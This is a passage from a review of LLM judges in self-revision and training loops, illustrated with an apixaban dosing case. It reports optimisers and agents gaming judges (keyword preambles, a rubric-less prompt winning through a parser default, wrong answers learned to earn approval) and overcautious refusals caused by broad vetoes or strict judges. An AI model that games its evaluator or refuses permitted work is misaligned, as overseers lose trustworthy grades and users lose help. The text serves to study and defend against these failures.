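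*GIER* (2025) provides a milder and more measurable example. It has models revise their answers in response to descriptions of what is missing. On questions about privacy policies, the models found more of the relevant sentences with each round, but a growing share of the sentences they picked were irrelevant. Across tasks, most of the gains came in the first three rounds, then flattened or reversed. A clinical loop that rewards completeness could similarly add irrelevant detail to a discharge summary, making it harder for the patient to find the instruction they have to follow.

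### Whether newer models still do it

The 2024 results come from models that nobody would now choose for a clinical agent. Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 with one model in both roles and human raters at every round. Later studies have tested parts of it, nearly all on non-clinical material.

The claim that context affects how a model grades its own work has held up best. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, write fixes for software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct. They used each bug's official tests to determine which fixes worked. The chance that a working fix got a higher rating than a broken one was 0.99 when the model rated its fix in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it did so in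 the same response as the fix, where 0.5 is guesswork.

Most of the inflation was in grades for broken code, where it does the most harm. The inflation depended mainly on whether the code appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. Telling the model outright that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. In a related test of security ratings with Claude Sonnet 4, a larger reasoning budget did not reliably help.

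Khullar and colleagues also found that, in the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared when a model rated code that another model had written, even in the same conversational format. A team could therefore validate its judge on a fixed set of notes from elsewhere, find excellent agreement, and then miss the drop in agreement when the judge grades its own notes in a loop. However, the coding tests used single ratings, with no revision afterwards.

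The benefit of a fresh conversation is less clear when the task is to find errors rather than give a score. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score (which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real) of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh one. This is weak evidence from a single-author preprint whose records contain no raw model output. Song had to discard one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

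Stated authorship can matter in other settings. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer to a question. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier session than when the argument was anonymous. Labelling the previous critique as the model's own may therefore make the model less likely to disagree with it, although the experiment tested persuasion, not grading.

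Newer models still approve their own inadequate work. In *RefineBench* (2025), models had up to five turns to revise their answers and could stop early. Most stopped, on average, around the third or fourth turn, yet the best model's pass rate was below 32% after five turns.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *ACE* (2026), an agent that edits slide presentations. A GPT-5.5 judge guides its revisions and also supplies one of the reported scores, for how well the slides follow the user's instructions. Self-correction raised that score by 0.94 points, but by only 0.61 and 0.56 when two models outside the loop did the scoring. The in-loop judge therefore overstated the improvement, but roughly 60% of it remained under outside scoring, whereas none of the gain in GPT-4's translations was real. Twenty-six people who compared versions blind also preferred the self-corrected slides more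 often than not.

Even when several rounds of revision produce a real gain, the critique may contribute little to it. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared three rounds with feedback to three rounds without it, and the average scores were 76% and 74% respectively. Given the same total budget in a single run, four of the models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, came within three points of their feedback scores, and Opus 5.5 did slightly better than with feedback. Before crediting its judge with an improvement, a clinical team should check how much the generator improves with extra time alone.

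When the loop rewrites a standing prompt, models differ widely in how readily they approve their own work. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models drafted new versions of their own prompts and decided which to adopt. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts and GPT-4o rejected 3.6%, though a higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

Self-review can also make grading too harsh. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model adjusted a rubric for checking summaries to match human labels, then reviewed the rubric without those labels. It tightened clauses that it flagged as exploitable by a judge. After one round, the share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. The more general problem may be that repeated self-review without outside information can move a standard away from what people meant, with grades becoming inflated when a high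 score is the goal.

During training, the grade has much more time to drift away from actual quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on reasoning problems with its own evaluation as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but much later it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that got a "yes" from the evaluator. Including known answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

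### Whether both roles share the same blind spots

Pan and colleagues attribute the inflation to the writer and judge being the same model. Both have the same weakness for shortcuts, so revision produces text that both misjudge. The study did not test this explanation with two different models. If they are right, a model should miss some errors as reliably in text from other sources as in its own drafts.

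Some evidence supports this claim. Xu and colleagues asked models to rephrase an unrelated system's translations in their own words, without trying to improve them. The rephrased versions scored worse on the reference-based metric, but the models tended to rate them as better. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations too low, and their bias shifted in their own favour after they reworded them. A model that prefers its own style would do so both when revising and when grading, so it would tend to miss this bias.

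*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler explanation for self-preference. A judge that cannot answer a question may favour a wrong answer whoever wrote it, which looks like self-preference when the answer is its own. The study compared how each judge voted on its own answers with how it voted on another model's. Only 51% of the examples of self-preference from earlier studies remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured effect. Incompetence therefore explained a good part of the apparent self-preference, but not the strongest cases. In the apixaban loop, an incompetent judge is just as dangerous as one that favours its own work, because a model that does not know the dose-reduction rule will write 5 mg and then approve it.

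The one study here on clinical material, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also finds that self-preference depends on the model. Eight models ranked and scored medical answers, including their own. All showed some self-preference, and two GPT judges showed the most. Claude Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also ranked that answer first, and its score inflation was only 0.02 points. The study did not include revision, so it measures the bias a judge would bring to the first round of a loop, not how that bias would change over ten rounds.

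Other results do not fit the explanation that the blind spot belongs to the model, because it should then persist in a fresh conversation. The offline GPT-3.5 judge stayed close to the humans, and Khullar and colleagues' models recognised broken code much better in a fresh conversation. Song also cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models without reasoning training. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else presented the same error. The models could recognise these mistakes, but the conversation they were in stopped them from correcting them.

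Blind spots also vary from one session to the next. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), measured how much reviewers' findings overlapped. Two sessions with the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. The same doubts about the data apply, but taken at face value, the figures mean that a model is only somewhat more likely to repeat its own oversights than another model's. How far errors carry over between model families is a separate question.

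The most direct test of whether a model inflates the grade of its own revisions is to keep the judge and replace the reviser. *Autorubric* (2026) did this for a loop that rewrites instructions for reviewing papers, first with Gemini 3 Flash as both judge and reviser, then with GPT-5.4 as the reviser. The final scores were similar, with overlapping uncertainty, and *Autorubric* concluded that this neither isolated a self-preference effect nor ruled one out.

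A further cause lies in the generator rather than the judge. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a wrong draft solution, told them to check it, and asked for a new one. On ten hard problems from a 2024 maths competition, GPT-OSS-20B solved 51.9% from scratch and 17.5% after seeing one wrong draft. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems (88.8% and 88.1%), but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on a set from the following year. Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch. When GPT-OSS-20B refined its own answers repeatedly, its accuracy declined round by round.

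If a draft about apixaban already contains a 5 mg dose, the next draft is more likely to contain it too, perhaps even after a critique flags it. This would help explain why true quality stalls while the score climbs.

There are at least two faults here, with different remedies. If the judge approves 5 mg because the conversation contains its earlier approval, the same model should reject that dose in a fresh session with the patient's details and the final draft but no history. If it approves 5 mg because it has not learned the rule, it will give the draft a 9 in the fresh session too. A second grading by the same model cannot expose that error. For this reason, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) did not let any judge score revisions that a judge had requested, since mistakes shared by the two judges would appear in the results as progress.

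## The case for giving fixed checks the last word

A dose calculator would catch the error that a second grading by the same model misses. For an 82-year-old who weighs 57 kg, it returns 2.5 mg, no matter how persuasive the draft's case for 5 mg is. On the third view, developers should keep the LLM judge for what only a reader can assess, such as whether an explanation makes sense, and let fixed checks overrule it.

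Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for giving fixed checks the last word, based on several months of running loops that rewrite standing prompts. Most of the prompts were for agents that review commercial contracts or check clauses against company policy. A separate loop rewrote the prompt of a judge that rates code quality, to bring its ratings closer to reference scores, and none of the loops used clinical material.

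Wahi still regards LLM judges as the only practical way to assess meaning at scale, but objects to giving them the final decision. A judge that is occasionally wrong does limited damage when a team uses it once, whereas an optimiser that runs for many rounds will find its mistakes and build on them.

### Four ways the grade went wrong

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes: bias in the judge, faults in the software around it, errors in the reference answers, and reward hacking by the optimiser or the agent. (The paper counts eleven failures but labels twelve.)

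In one example of judge bias, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. It described the error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to read more carefully would probably not have helped, because it had already examined the faulty code and classed the fault as a strength.

The strangest failure came from the surrounding software, in an early prototype of the loop that rewrote the judge's prompt. The loop measured success by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and human ratings on a five-point scale:

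MAE = (1/N) × Σ |judge's rating − human rating|

The original prompt had an error of 0.96, so the judge was typically about a point off. The optimiser then proposed a version that replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings. The software could not read this output, so its error-handling code recorded a 3 on every dimension. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell to 0.92. The loop selected the prompt with no rubric as the winner, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

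For example, suppose people rate three repositories 2, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4 and 5 puts them in the right order but has an average error of 1. A broken judge that gives everything a 3 has an average error of only 0.67. Rank correlation would expose the broken judge, because constant ratings contain no ranking. A clinical loop would have the same weakness if its software recorded an unreadable safety verdict as "no concern".

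The errors in the reference answers came from a program that converted reviewers' comments into labels. If a certain piece of text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but had a "compliant" label. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge marked its answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to improve agreement with the label.

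Something similar has happened with clinical material, though in training a model rather than rewriting a prompt. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, examined MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical score calculations, and estimated that at least 27% of its test labels were wrong or impossible to compute. They trained one copy of a small model on the original labels and another on labels recomputed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 50 disputed cases that physicians worked out themselves, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% accuracy and the other averaged 51.9%. The gap would be smaller on ordinary cases, where the two sets of labels mostly agree.

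Wahi describes a case of reward hacking in which an optimiser exploited a judge's preference for certain keywords by having the agent open every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations. In another suite of tests, the pass rate was perfect, although true capability was about 68%.

### The acceptance rule

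Wahi's system, PROCTOR, applies a two-part rule to every proposed change to a prompt. Let M be 1 if the change passes the mechanical checks, T be 1 if a reviewing model approves it, and R be the agent's measured pass rate:

apply the change only if M = 1 and T = 1

keep the change only if R after ≥ R before

In practice, a change goes through these steps:

1. One model diagnoses why cases failed and a second drafts a change. A third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of the three has tools or can see any files. Only a coordinating agent can run tests and edit the prompt, so no component both proposes a change and applies it.
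2. Code checks the draft before the Teacher sees it. It rejects drafts that add more than one example, make more than two edits (five for an approved restructuring), tell the agent to read files or run commands, or break the prompt's format. The Teacher cannot reverse a rejection.
3. The Teacher assesses what code cannot, mainly whether a new rule would hold for unseen cases. A contract length limit taken from a published standard passes. The same limit, inferred from three cases that happened to fail, does not, even if the wording is identical.
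4. The coordinating agent applies the change and reruns the visible cases. If the pass rate has fallen, it restores the old prompt.
5. The coordinating agent also runs a frozen held-out set, which it put aside before the first round and never shows to the other models. If the pass rate improves on the visible cases but not on these, it records a warning. The warning doesn't block the change.
6. If an agent passes every case, including planted ones that no honest agent can pass, a person or program checks for leaked answers before anyone trusts the result.

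The idea for planted cases came from an accident. The answer key for one contract case treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so agents that passed the case must have got the answer some other way. A planted case can reveal a leak even if the developers don't know how it happened.

Others have used the same idea to test coding agents. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, alters the tests in existing programming problems so that a pass indicates cheating. In a simple example from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an agent has to write a function that recognises palindromes, ignoring punctuation and case. One of the five tests requires the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama", which is a palindrome under those rules. Code that passes all five tests must therefore violate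 the specification.

*EvilGenie* (2025) points out that this method can miss agents that cheat but still fail a test. It would also miss Wahi's keyword preamble, which exploited the judge without access to the answers. The planted case also has to stay hidden from the optimiser, which may otherwise treat it as an ordinary failure and rewrite the prompt to satisfy it, as it did with the mislabelled tax clauses.

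A clinical test set could include an apixaban case with an expected dose of 3.7 mg, which the drug's label does not support. Ye and colleagues found some less artificial candidates among MedCalc-Bench's unanswerable questions. One involves a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar is low. They recommend crediting a model that declines to answer. A model that gives a number may have made a mistake, whereas an answer of 3.7 mg in the apixaban case would be hard to explain unless the expected answer had leaked.

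### Six rounds of improving the judge

People who favour a strong judge and a good rubric would say that Wahi should have fixed the judge. Wahi tried this on 54 code repositories. The table shows how often the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
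| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

In rounds 2 to 5, the rubric's instructions on what to look for were changed, and exact agreement never rose above its starting level. In round 6, the rubric stayed the same, but the judge had to write its explanation before its score. Wahi concludes that rubric wording is only advice that a model can ignore, and that the changes that worked removed one of the model's options. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that could take invalid shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The agents took such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and telling them to keep their work valid reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points.

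The plateau is more convincing than the final jump. Exact matches rose from 25 in round 1 to 28 in round 6, and Wahi ran each version once. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. A model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement between two models.

Better criteria can still help, despite the plateau. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a rubric built from medical sources roughly doubled a judge's detection of planted clinical errors. That rubric gave the judge relevant facts, whereas Wahi mostly changed the instructions on how severely to mark.

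### How much the checks achieved

Wahi reports 13 automatic rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds across ten suites. In the six most persuasive cases, the Teacher approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A system that gave the Teacher the final decision would have kept all six changes.

Of the other seven rejections, three were of changes that told the agent to use tools, and one came from the planted case. Two were for too many examples, but only because the models' instructions allowed three and the code allowed one. The last was of the placeholder prompt, which a person caught, so it shouldn't count as automatic.

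A larger problem with the re-measurement step is that the final decision still depends on an LLM judge in the two free-form contract suites, where an answer passes if the judge agrees that it meets the stated requirement. The keyword preamble, for instance, would easily have satisfied "R after ≥ R before". For the rule to work as claimed, at least some of R has to come from something other than a language model.

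Wahi, the paper's only author, worked with one family of models on systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The suites contained 9 to 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and Wahi did not compare the same loop with and without the checks. The paper is good evidence that these failures occur in working systems, but it can't establish how common they are or how much an agent improves when fixed checks have the last word.

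A controlled experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* provides part of that comparison, for revisions of single answers. Models had to satisfy requirements that a program could check, such as length and format. Their first answers met 84% of these requirements. After one round of feedback from a judge that saw only the answer, they met 70%. The revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the models had already met. The models met 90% when the feedback was the program's own list of failures.

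The program also scored the results, so 90% is a best case. An LLM judge that could see the requirements reached 88%, and simply telling the model to revise reached 87%. Exact feedback therefore had a large advantage over a judge that couldn't see the requirements, but only a small one over a judge that could.

Fixed checks may be more useful for refusing answers than for improving them. *GANDR*, a 2026 system for drafting legal answers, tells its critic to pass a draft only if every automated report is positive. Of 925 runs, 912 passed in the first round. The other 13 used up their rewrites without passing, and the system marked them as failures instead of presenting them as finished.

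### A veto on the apixaban dose

For stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation, the calculator needs only two lines:

criteria met = (age ≥ 80) + (weight ≤ 60 kg) + (creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL)

dose = 2.5 mg twice daily if criteria met ≥ 2, otherwise 5 mg twice daily

Each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The 82-year-old scores at least 2, so the calculator rejects the third revision despite its score of 9 out of 10. The loop can return the draft with the reason for rejection, and withhold the next version if it still recommends 5 mg. The bleeding warnings and monitoring plan could make up for the dose in a weighted total, but they cannot override this check.

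The same would apply to a hypothetical case in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 article on legal liability. In it, an AI system recommends 5 mg to a patient who meets all three criteria and cites a fabricated source. A busy doctor might believe the citation, but it would not affect the calculator's result.

A fixed check has the last word only if code applies the veto. *ProMedical* (2026) has "One-Vote Veto" rules for serious errors in medical answers, but a language model decides whether an answer has broken one. A judge that accepts an incorrect 5 mg dose would not veto the answer.

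The calculator also has to check whether its rule applies. On the FDA label, the two-of-three rule covers only atrial fibrillation. A patient with a new deep vein thrombosis should take 10 mg twice daily for a week, then 5 mg, and a calculator that ignored the diagnosis could wrongly veto both doses. It could also approve a dangerous dose. If the 82-year-old were taking the antifungal itraconazole, which raises apixaban levels, the label's advice would be to avoid the combination, but the two-line calculator would still approve 2.5 mg.

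The correct apixaban dose can depend on the country. According to *Clinical Evidence for the Choice of the Direct Oral Anticoagulant*, European rules set the dose at 2.5 mg in severe kidney disease regardless of age and weight, while the US keeps the two-of-three rule. A 70-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min would therefore get 2.5 mg in Europe and 5 mg in the US. An Australian hospital audit, *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Apixaban Prescribing Within a Single‐Centre Tertiary Hospital*, also accepted the lower dose for patients with severely reduced kidney function.

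Doctors would also disagree with the calculator. In *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome*, an analysis of the AUGUSTUS trial, 229 of 2,290 patients on apixaban received the reduced dose, and 139 of those did not meet the criteria for it. Another 8 met the criteria but received the full 5 mg dose. A strict calculator would have rejected all 147 prescriptions, mostly because the dose was too low. Some were probably mistakes, but others may have reflected a concern the calculator had no field for.

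Calculators contain bugs. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in that benchmark's calculators, including wrong formulas. Correct code can also receive wrong inputs. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin. If a fixed check has the last word, its mistakes will stand, so someone has to test it as carefully as the judge.

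### Judgement that has no calculator

The main objection is that much clinical judgement cannot be reduced to a formula. The apixaban calculator applies only after someone has decided to prescribe apixaban. Whether a frail 82-year-old should take an anticoagulant at all depends on her bleeding history, her other illnesses and what she wants.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) suggests that a calculator may cover only part of a decision. It tested a system that combines a language model with fixed rules to plan treatment from clinical guidelines. Removing the system's cancer-stage calculator lowered exact staging accuracy by 18.8 percentage points, but lowered agreement on the final plan by only 1.3. Supplying all nine guidelines instead of the relevant one reduced treatment agreement by 15.7 points, so choosing the right guidance affected the plan far more than calculating the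 exact stage.

Some doses have no single correct value. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free AI tools about antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury, including some on continuous dialysis. Experts often recommend a range in these cases, and reference sources disagree. Claude's answers agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 69.3% of the time, but with a standard hospital drug reference only 27.7%. A fixed check based on the drug reference would have rejected many answers that agreed with the investigators' reading.

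Even so, a range can rule out a bad answer. In one case, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for a 10 kg child. The literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg a day, or 80 to 120 mg per kilogram. A range check would have caught this error without choosing the best dose.

Deciding automatically whether a rule applies is harder. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 language models on pairs of cases in which a change to the patient's details made a medication rule apply or stop applying. The models were better at applying rules than at withdrawing them, and often kept a warning after acknowledging that the reason for it was absent. If a language model decides when to run the calculator, the loop again depends on model judgement.

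Vetoes that apply too widely can also cause problems. *MDIA*, a 2026 clinical agent, checks drugs against the patient's condition when it writes documents such as patient leaflets. When its developers extended the check to every kind of task, the agent's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50, because it refused harmless educational questions that mentioned drugs. Hospitals have had similar trouble with prescribing software. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, describes an alert that came close to blocking prescriptions outright and caused clinically important delays in treatment. It also cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A veto would be safer if it stopped the agent from issuing a recommendation but left the doctor free to prescribe.

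Supporters of fixed checks can accept all this, since they want rules to overrule the judge only where reliable rules exist. But a veto on one part of an answer does not reduce the optimisation pressure on the rest. Once the calculator has set the apixaban dose, the generator can raise its score only through the parts that only the judge assesses, such as the rationale and the case for prescribing an anticoagulant at all.

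## Whether a stronger or unrelated judge closes the gap

A team still has to choose a judge for the parts of an answer that no fixed check covers. The three views differ on how much a stronger judge, or one from another model family, would help.

The two studies that test this most directly, both from 2026, appear to conflict. In one, a stronger judge prevented most of the damage, while in the other, larger judges and judges from other model families accepted most of the same wrong answers. Both studies are mainly about training a model, so neither directly shows what happens when an agent repeatedly revises its recommendation for one patient.

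### A weak and a strong judge on medical rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric. A judge marked every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

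reward = weight of criteria met / weight of all criteria

Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The held-out grader was a panel of three frontier models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On medical answers generated before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria and the weak judge on 82.9%.

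To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured how much of that credit the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the judge starts to credit ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

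With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained larger 14B and 32B versions on the medical prompts with the weak judge, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the judge. When real improvement slows, the model earns fewer new genuine credits, so false ones make up a larger share of the new credits. The rewards are more direct evidence. In the medical run, the weak judge's reward kept climbing, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

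The scores on HealthBench show the same split. These come from 1,000 conversations that played no part in training, with GPT-4.1 applying the benchmark's physician-written criteria:

| Training step | Score after training with the weak judge | Score after training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
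| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain, calculated from the paper's scores (the paper reports 25%). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

Even with the weak judge, the model ended training better than it started. The developers could have kept the full gain by stopping at step 200, but they could not have identified that step from the weak judge's reward, which was highest at or near the end of training.

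Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Language models described and sorted the errors, which fell into three groups of similar size. The apixaban examples here are invented:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement. A criterion might ask for the reduced dose and the reason for it, and the judge might credit a draft that gives only the dose.
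- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. A criterion might require advice to seek urgent help for black stools, and the judge might credit "watch for bleeding".
- In 29.4%, the judge matched the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim. A criterion might require 2.5 mg for this patient, and the judge might credit a remark that older patients sometimes need a lower dose.

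The last kind is the most dangerous in this example, because the draft could make that remark and still recommend 5 mg. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should reduce the first kind but would do little about the others.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

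The panel is not a perfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with medical experts' pass or fail labels on about 3,200 criteria, using macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong judge scored 80.2, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3. Because the panel's members matched the experts about as well as the strong judge did, some of the strong judge's 15–21% rate may be the panel's mistakes. The rate also excludes any mistake that the judge shared with even one panel member.

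The difference between the judges is more reliable than either judge's rate, although each configuration had only one training run. A stronger judge applies whatever rubric it receives, so it cannot correct flaws in the rubric.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the same model to write and judge answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems, then graded them without the correct solutions. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. The judge saw only the problem and the answer with its working, so a shared conversation history cannot explain the results.

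Zhou also compared each final answer with the known solution, which neither the generator nor the judge received. Across three runs on 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20, leaving a gap of 0.74 between the two after training.

The gap follows from three numbers: the accuracy *a*, the false-positive rate FPR, and the false-negative rate FNR, which is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes the right answers that it does not reject, plus the wrong answers that it accepts:

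pass rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives:

judge–truth gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

In one of the three runs, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers after training and rejected about 3.5% of right ones. Accuracy was 0.20, so the gap was 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72.

A judge can overcredit only wrong answers, and false negatives make the gap smaller, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the agent's accuracy. If an agent is right 80% of the time, the gap is at most 20 percentage points.

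This bound follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is useful because it shows where a large gap is possible. The main experiment suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only 0.09. But this was a single run, and the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

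A small gap is therefore not enough for clinical use. The gap at the Mayo Clinic was small partly because the 50 right answers the judge rejected more than offset the 35 wrong ones it accepted. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a judge that accepts everything has a gap of only two points but catches none of the dangerous answers.

A control experiment shows that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation. When Zhou repeated the training but rewarded answers that matched the known solution, the judge's overestimate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by three points. However, when Gemma-3-12B took both roles, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

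### Panels that share the same mistakes

Zhou next gave the Qwen3-4B answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. These are the results from one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
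| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all required to accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Requiring unanimous approval is the strictest way to combine judges, but the three-family panel still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs. In the run shown, it accepted 55% and was barely stricter than Llama alone.

Llama's lower figure mainly reflects a harsher judge rather than a more accurate one. After training, it accepted only about 65% of the right answers, so it had become almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

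Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no influence on the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaging the verdicts of four models from different families did not prevent the collapse either, and accuracy eventually fell while the reward rose.

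A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the calculation for J judges whose errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ:

equivalent number of independent judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine judges on 1,000 labelled, non-clinical items, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

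Agreement within a panel cannot reveal a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that any error common to all the judges can be moved into the assumed quality of the answer without changing any score. If three judges each give the apixaban draft a 9, the draft may be excellent or all three may have missed a problem with the dose, and telling which requires information from outside the panel.

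Judges share errors on clinical material too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one automated judge had made on HealthBench criteria. Three LLM judges repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across all the study's datasets, the three judges' median verdict never beat the best individual judge, although that judge had an advantage because it was chosen on the same items. Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with clinicians and found that combining the judges improved agreement only slightly, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). These results are for fixed answers, with no optimisation against the judges.

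Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one experiment, a strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it had known all the answers before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it still knew most of the capitals.

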